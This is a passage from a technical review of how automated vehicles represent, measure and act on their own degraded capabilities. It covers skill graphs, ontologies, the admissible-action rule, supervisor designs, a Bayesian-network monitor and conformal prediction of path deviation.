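Metrics such as acceleration, delay and distance error have different units, so developers have to convert them to a common scale before the system can add or compare them. Some metrics also depend on each other. If a dirty camera makes the estimates of both the angle and the distance to a lane marking less certain, a simple sum counts the same fault twice. Developers also have no obvious basis for choosing the weights, which may need to change with the situation, as the cruise control example shows.

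Bergmiller's fuzzy logic mainly addresses the problem of different units by replacing measurements with graded categories such as "good" and "bad". The system combines these categories at each higher level to give a rough estimate for every node. Someone still has to choose weights indirectly, by deciding where "good" ends and which combinations count as bad. Schubert and colleagues later used fuzzy rules written by experts and acknowledged a loss of traceability and objectivity.

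Nolte and colleagues propose an ontology, a formal, machine-readable description of things and their relations. They took the idea from research on computing grids, where engineers must judge the quality of services made up of many parts. In their ontology, each ability has one or more metrics, a performance level and a link to the software that implements it. The system can use these links to find redundant components and, if it can reconfigure itself, to assemble a replacement with a suitable metric.

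To avoid double counting, every combined metric has a history of the metrics it came from and the rules for combining them. If two inputs draw on the same camera measurement, the history shows it. However, the history can't show a common cause outside the graph. For example, heavy rain can weaken a camera, a laser scanner and the tyres' grip at the same time, even though their metrics may share no history. Developers would need a model of how rain affects each of them, which the ontology would not supply by itself.

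Nolte and colleagues warn against overstating the power of ontologies, which they regard as a tool for finding solutions rather than as ready-made solutions. They leave open how to choose the metrics, combine them and calculate the effect on higher nodes. Developers can record these choices systematically in the ontology, but doing so does not show that a particular choice is right.

### Building the graphs automatically

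Even without metrics, a skill graph takes a lot of work to build. Experts drew the early ones by hand, without clear rules for where to start or when a graph was complete. They sometimes forgot skills or dependencies. Several manoeuvres share parts of their graphs, so a change in one graph could leave another out of date.

In *A Knowledge-based Approach for the Automatic Construction of Skill Graphs* (2021), Jatzkowski, Menzel and colleagues automated much of this work. In their method, experts draw a base graph of the skills that each behaviour, such as lane keeping, requires on any road. They also fill an ontology with road features, the skills each feature calls for and the dependencies between skills. The road features came from German construction guidelines and traffic regulations, for motorways and cities. The skills and dependencies came from expert knowledge, because no complete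 catalogue of driving skills existed.

A user then selects a behaviour and the features present in the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). The program loads the base graph and adds the skills that those features require. It then adds any missing skills that the new ones depend on, and repeats this until none are missing. It produces the finished graph and a record of why it added each skill.

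For lane keeping, the base graph includes skills for perceiving the course of the lane, estimating the vehicle's position in it and controlling its sideways motion. If the user selects solid and dashed lane markings, the program adds a skill for perceiving markings in general and one for each type. The graph also keeps the option of finding the lane with a digital map. A vehicle may not need both methods, so developers can remove one later.

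Jatzkowski and colleagues used a program to generate graphs for several behaviours and many combinations of road features. Experts who reviewed the graphs found no missing skills or dependencies. Comparing them with hand-drawn graphs revealed inconsistencies, missing dependencies and, in rare cases, missing skills in the hand-drawn ones. The researchers don't report how many graphs or errors there were, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They describe the program as a proof of concept.

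The method is good at removing slips, such as forgetting a dependency that the ontology already contains or updating only some of the graphs after the ODD changes. It can't supply knowledge that the experts never entered. If they overlook a skill, it will be missing from every graph that needs it, although they only have to correct the ontology once. The user can make mistakes too. For example, roads without lane markings may require extra skills, but the program adds them only if someone has modelled the missing markings as a feature of the ODD.

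To avoid dependence on a particular ODD, Pfab and colleagues merged six published descriptions of the driving task into one general graph, meant to apply to human, remote and automated driving. They checked it against tasks from the German driving test, among other things. Merging the descriptions reduces the risk that one team's oversight shapes the whole graph, but a gap common to all six would remain.

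The automatically built graphs are also too detailed for monitoring. Each type of traffic sign gets its own perception skill, while monitoring mainly requires checking whether the vehicle can still recognise signs in general, and it is easier to find a metric for that. Jatzkowski and colleagues suggest grouping such skills. They also leave weather out when building the graphs, because it affects how well a vehicle performs a skill but not whether it needs the skill. That makes sense for a skill graph, but an ability graph has to include the effect of the weather, which developers still have to work out separately.

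## How can a vehicle measure its capabilities and act on them while driving?

Measuring a capability is useful only if the result can change how the vehicle drives. In their 2020 taxonomy, Nolte and colleagues proposed a decision rule for this. The vehicle starts from all the actions its developers designed it for, where an action is a driving manoeuvre such as stopping or changing lanes. It removes the actions that its surroundings make too risky and those that its present capabilities can't support. Whatever remains is admissible. In set notation:

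A_adm = A_env ∩ A_int

- A is the full set of actions, open to a vehicle that has every capability it needs in its operational design domain (ODD).
- A_env is the part of A left after removing actions that the surroundings make too risky, for example because a collision is too likely.
- A_int is the part of A left after removing actions for which the vehicle's capabilities are insufficient.
- A_adm is the set of admissible actions. The sign ∩ means that an action must belong to both A_env and A_int.

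The aim is to keep the vehicle within a safe part of S, the set of all its possible states. An action a takes the vehicle from its current state s to a new state s′, which must lie in that safe part.

Running the formula's two filters separately would be dangerous. If one filter assumes good brakes and the other a dry road, both may let through a manoeuvre that the car can't perform safely with weak brakes on a wet road. Each filter therefore has to use the actual state of both the car and the road. The notation doesn't require this, but Nolte and colleagues make it possible by leaving both judgements to the stage at which the vehicle assesses the whole situation.

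### Two partly blind cars at an intersection

Nolte and colleagues illustrate the rule with two automated cars that are about to drive straight through an intersection. The blue car can't detect anything behind it, and the red car can't detect anything to its left. Both cars otherwise work perfectly.

The blue car can detect every arm of the intersection and a cyclist riding beside it in a bike lane. It can't detect whether another vehicle is close behind, so it should not brake hard. Turning right could cause a collision with the cyclist. The car may still stop gently, let the cyclist pass, turn left behind another vehicle or go straight on. Going straight on is best for its mission, so the fault has little effect on the mission.

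The red car can't see one arm of the intersection, so it can't tell whether crossing traffic is coming. Its only admissible action is to stop.

The example is hypothetical, and Nolte and colleagues assume that the human road users keep going straight at constant speed. If the cyclist swerved in front of the blue car, hard braking might be the only way to avoid a collision, but the rule would forbid it because there might be a vehicle behind. A filter that only accepts or rejects actions can't weigh a possible collision from behind against a nearly certain one in front.

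### What if no action is admissible?

Nolte and colleagues say that A_env and A_int "in general" have some actions in common, but they don't prove it. Later work from the institute is more cautious. In *Conformal Prediction of Motion Control Performance for an Automated Vehicle*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that a damaged vehicle might perform every available manoeuvre too poorly. Their software can then inform the decision but can't resolve it. Reuter and colleagues add a last resort for when the software rejects every candidate, a "minimal risk manoeuvre" such as a controlled stop in the vehicle's lane.

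Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that a vehicle which simply stops, without analysing its surroundings, isn't minimising risk. In an earlier study, several of them simulated a remotely driven car that loses its radio link on a city road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that stopping this way can be unsafe.

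Brettin and colleagues' main example is an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain and calls a remote operator, who steers it through. If the link fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and the automated system isn't designed to drive there. They propose a dedicated system whose only task is the minimal risk manoeuvre, and would allow remote driving only where this system can perform it.

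The same approach would help with the decision rule. A vehicle keeps at least one admissible action if it enters only places where it has already checked that it could still stop at an acceptable risk after a fault, provided that the fault doesn't also disable the stopping system. By contrast, the international standard ISO 23793-1 treats the stopping manoeuvre as a function of the automated driving system rather than of a dedicated system.

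### Monitoring from a separate supervisor

Other designers have put the monitoring in a separate layer. Nolte and colleagues discuss two designs from 2018. In the first, by Törngren and others, a nominal channel drives the vehicle. A supervisor channel checks it against safety constraints and contains a reduced version of the driving functions that the system can switch to.

The second, by Colwell and others, was partly motivated by the Braunschweig work. It uses a "restricted operational domain", the part of the ODD where the vehicle can still operate despite its current faults. Health monitors report faults to a manager, which works out the current restrictions. Another monitor checks whether the vehicle is within them, and a supervisor selects the operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre. If a fault shortens a sensor's range, the vehicle can keep driving where the shorter range is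 enough and may still complete its trip.

Nolte and colleagues object that the two-channel design seems able only to switch between full and reduced functions. They find no way for the supervisor's results to influence decisions in the nominal channel. For example, a car with a failed rear sensor should be able to stay in its lane and cancel lane changes without handing over to a reduced driving system. The objection applies less to Colwell's design, which calculates what the vehicle can still do, although its developers left feeding the results into the driving software to future work.

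This criticism omits an advantage of separate supervision. A simple mechanism, such as the steering limiter on the group's own protective vehicle, is easier to develop to a strict safety standard than a whole driving system. Nolte and colleagues want a vehicle to be able both to adapt its tactical decisions and to switch to a fast fallback layer for critical faults.

Combining them creates a new problem, because several parts of the vehicle may respond to the same fault. Schlatow, Möstl and colleagues argue in *Self-Awareness in Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2017) that the driving functions, the hardware and software platform, and concerns such as timing and security can't each be monitored in isolation, because their responses may conflict, even with catastrophic effects. Suppose a computer overheats and the platform slows it down to protect it. The perception software then detects obstacles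 later, and unless the driving software is informed of the delay, the car keeps going at a speed that is no longer safe. Maurer and Nolte were among the paper's eight authors, and its argument underlies the architecture models in the group's later self-representation.

### A monitor built from expert judgement

The group's first prototype of a capability monitor for an automated vehicle appeared in 2024. Schubert, Kaufmann, Nolte and Maurer chose to monitor longitudinal motion control, the capability to keep a desired speed or stop. This capability depends on the vehicle being able to accelerate, decelerate and estimate its own motion.

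The researchers built the monitor for a vehicle from UNICARagil, a German research project that produced four driverless prototypes. The vehicle has hydraulic brakes, and the electric motor at each wheel can also slow it down. The monitor assessed the motion estimate using the uncertainty of the vehicle's horizontal position, and the motors using error signals. Supply voltage was another possible measure for the motors. The researchers assumed that the hydraulic brakes and the computers worked perfectly.

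The monitor is a Bayesian network, a graph that stores how probable each state of a node is, given the states of the nodes it depends on. Each node can be "good", "probably good", "probably bad" or "bad". Experts wrote a rule for every combination of inputs, and the software turned the rules into probabilities. It then condensed the four probabilities for each node into one quality value:

b = 0.5 + (p₁ + 0.33p₂ − 0.33p₃ − p₄) / 2

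Here p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of the four states, from good to bad. A node that is certainly good gets 100%, and one that is certainly bad gets 0%.

In the test scenario, the vehicle drives along a straight one-way road at 50 km/h and can either keep to its speed or stop. The researchers replayed data recorded in the real vehicle and altered them to simulate faults. After 2 seconds, one or two of the four motors failed. After 3.8 seconds, the position became less certain, as might happen when buildings block satellite signals. The quality values fell as follows:

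| Quality value | One motor fails | Two motors fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | about 63% | about 37% |
| Motion control for keeping to the speed | about 54% | below 34% |
| The same, after the position also becomes uncertain | 34% at the lowest | about 27% at the lowest |

The value for decelerating stayed at 90% or more because the hydraulic brakes still worked, so the value for stopping fell only slightly. The researchers suggest ruling out any manoeuvre whose value is below 50%. Under that rule, a vehicle with one failed motor could keep driving until its position became uncertain, and would then have to stop.

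The values for accelerating come mostly from the experts' ratings. Experts had rated the drive system "probably good" with three working motors and "probably bad" with two. If the monitor gave the applicable rating a probability of 100%, the formula would give 66.5% and 33.5%, close to the 63% and 37% in the test. The software passed the effect of a fault up through the graph and produced different results for the two manoeuvres. But nobody compared the values with how well a damaged vehicle drives, so the 50% limit has no measured connection to risk.

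The scenario also left out mild degradation steps. A vehicle with three working motors and a poor satellite signal might manage well at 30 km/h, but it could only keep its speed or stop. Adding options and situations requires many more rules. If each node has four states, a node with three inputs already needs 64 rules. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that their rules apply only to this scenario and that extending the method to many scenarios would be impractical. They want to replace expert judgement with quantitative analysis.

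### Predicting how far a damaged car will stray

Two studies of motion control, both done entirely by researchers at the Braunschweig institute, describe software that lets a vehicle measure its capabilities and act on them while driving. The software predicts the greatest distance the vehicle will stray sideways from its planned path during a manoeuvre. This avoids the weakness of Siedersberger's monitoring, which detected a problem only after the manoeuvre.

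The studies simulate MOBILE, a research vehicle that can drive, brake and steer each wheel separately. When one wheel fails, the vehicle's controller uses the others to compensate, which makes the effect of a fault hard to calculate with a simple physical model. The researchers trained a neural network on simulated drives to predict this effect. Its inputs describe the manoeuvre, the road and how much steering and torque each wheel still has. The vehicle has to detect its faults correctly before it can use the network's predictions.

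The network predicts a range for the greatest deviation. The researchers check the network on simulated drives that they kept out of its training, and adjust the ranges until they contain the true value in the desired share of cases, called the coverage. This method, conformal prediction, works with any network design. It guarantees the coverage only if new cases come from the same distribution as the ones used for the adjustment.

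Schubert and colleagues first tried it on 20,000 simulated lane changes to the left. They combined 50 stretches of Braunschweig's inner ring road with 20 versions of the manoeuvre and 20 states of the vehicle, including an undamaged one. Coverage was within 1.6 percentage points of the target at all six levels tested, but below it at four of them. At a target of 95%, for example, coverage was 93.7%. Half of the ranges at that level were narrower than 6 cm, but the ranges were much wider where the deviation was large.

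The choice of coverage can decide whether a manoeuvre is allowed. In one simulated example, a front wheel can steer to only about 2% of its normal angle, and the car has 41 cm of free space on each side. For a lane change with acceleration limited to 3 m/s², the software predicted a deviation of up to 24 cm at 95% coverage and up to 53 cm at 99%, so the lane change would be allowed only at 95%. The car strayed 19 cm, which means that 99% coverage would have ruled out a manoeuvre the car could perform. At 95% coverage, however, the software can underestimate the deviation. For a gentler lane change with the same damage, it predicted at most 3 cm, but the car strayed 10 cm, which was harmless only because there was plenty of room.

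An overall coverage figure can also hide poor predictions for particular kinds of road. In May 2026, Reuter and colleagues addressed this with "equalised coverage", which requires the software to reach the target in each group of cases. They trained one network on all the training data but adjusted its ranges separately for straighter and more curved roads. They divided the two groups at a curvature of 0.003 per metre, or a bend with a radius of about 333 metres.

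They ran 33,300 simulations, combining 222 stretches of the same ring road with 15 manoeuvres and 10 vehicle states. The manoeuvres now included lane changes in both directions and staying in lane, at 30 to 50 km/h. For a target of 90%, the results on 4,000 test cases were:

| Coverage | Ordinary method | Equalised method |
|---|---|---|
| All roads | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Straighter roads | 94.3% | 90.5% |
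| More curved roads | 84.8% | 90.8% |

The ordinary method met its target overall, but on curved roads about 15% of the true values fell outside the predicted range. The equalised method reduced this to about 9%, with wider ranges on those roads. Some of these misses are harmless, because a value also falls outside the range when the car strays less than predicted.

Reuter and colleagues equalised coverage by curvature, which gave them the best results, but not by damage. Yet in one of their statistical tests, uncertainty was most strongly linked to whether at least two of the steering and torque values had dropped to 10% or less. They don't report coverage separately for badly damaged vehicles, so the software might be least reliable for the vehicles that need it most, despite the 90% figure.

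In an example with a parked vehicle blocking the lane, the predictor did allow a tactical response. The car had about 75 cm of room on each side. With heavily damaged steering, the predicted deviation was up to 87 cm for the most abrupt lane change but 45 cm for the gentlest. The car could therefore reject the abrupt manoeuvre and still drive around the obstacle. This would be hard for a system that can only switch to a fallback.

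However, a target of 90% is far too low for a safety decision, and raising it to 99.999% would take about 100,000 adjustment runs for every group. Schubert and colleagues leave others to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. Both studies used real road geometry but a simulated vehicle, and Reuter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee reliable predictions on the road without real-world tests. Their method also doesn't assess whether the car has planned a good path or detected a pedestrian.

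### From one capability to a whole vehicle

The prototype and the two prediction studies all concern motion control, which is easier to measure than perception. Monitoring a whole vehicle also requires measurements from perception, localisation, planning and the computers, which are usually built by different teams. The autotech.agil project took on this task with the four UNICARagil prototypes. In *AUTOtech.agil*, van Kempen, Lampe and colleagues (2023) describe it as a three-year project with about 25 million euros of public funding, 12 industry partners and 17 university chairs. Each software module was to send its output with a "quality vector", a measure of how well the module was performing, and a system-wide monitor was to combine these vectors. They wrote that two of the main challenges were collecting the quality data systematically and working out how the parts affect each other.

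Collecting the data was partly an organisational problem. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) report in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* that teams often didn't know what information others needed or who should specify it. The researchers, from Braunschweig, Darmstadt and Aachen, developed a process for agreeing on performance indicators, the quantities a system uses to judge its performance, and on the interfaces that deliver them.

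For example, safety engineers want to know how likely the software is to miss a pedestrian at a crossing, but the car can't measure this directly because it can't detect its own misses. The specialists who built the perception software can suggest substitute measures, such as the neural network's uncertainty estimates, the weather, or the time of day. They also know what can make their software fail, such as sunlight overexposing the camera, a plastic bag covering the lens, or a computer overheating, so they might add a temperature reading and a warning signal.

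Coordinators collect the proposed indicators in a shared log, with a description, unit and range of values for each, and merge duplicates. System engineers then check whether the vehicle can deliver the data. If an interface proves impossible, the vehicle has to do without that indicator, or the teams have to find another.

The project used the process to specify interfaces for various functions. In the researchers' experience, clear roles and joint workshops helped, but they did not compare this with teams that worked differently. They did not achieve full traceability from each requirement to its interface. The process also leaves out the thresholds at which performance becomes too poor, and the researchers found no simple way to include the vehicle's responses. The process can therefore supply the measurements for the decision rule, but not A_int itself.

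Companies have also developed their own monitoring. Schubert and colleagues cite the "robot monitor" of Zoox, an American robotaxi company, which is meant to assess the health of the whole vehicle, both hardware and software. It detects faults and coordinates redundant subsystems. Schubert and colleagues see similar principles at Waymo. They rely on the companies' own safety reports from 2021 and know of no published account of how either company chooses its indicators.

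A 2019 white paper by carmakers and suppliers including BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen and Intel is closer to the group's method. It lists capabilities that a vehicle must retain at a certain level after a failure until it reaches a minimal risk condition. Nolte and colleagues consider this very similar to their 2017 proposal, in which developers attach safety goals to capabilities. These examples show that industry shares the aim of monitoring the whole vehicle, but they don't show that any company uses ability graphs or the Braunschweig decision rule.
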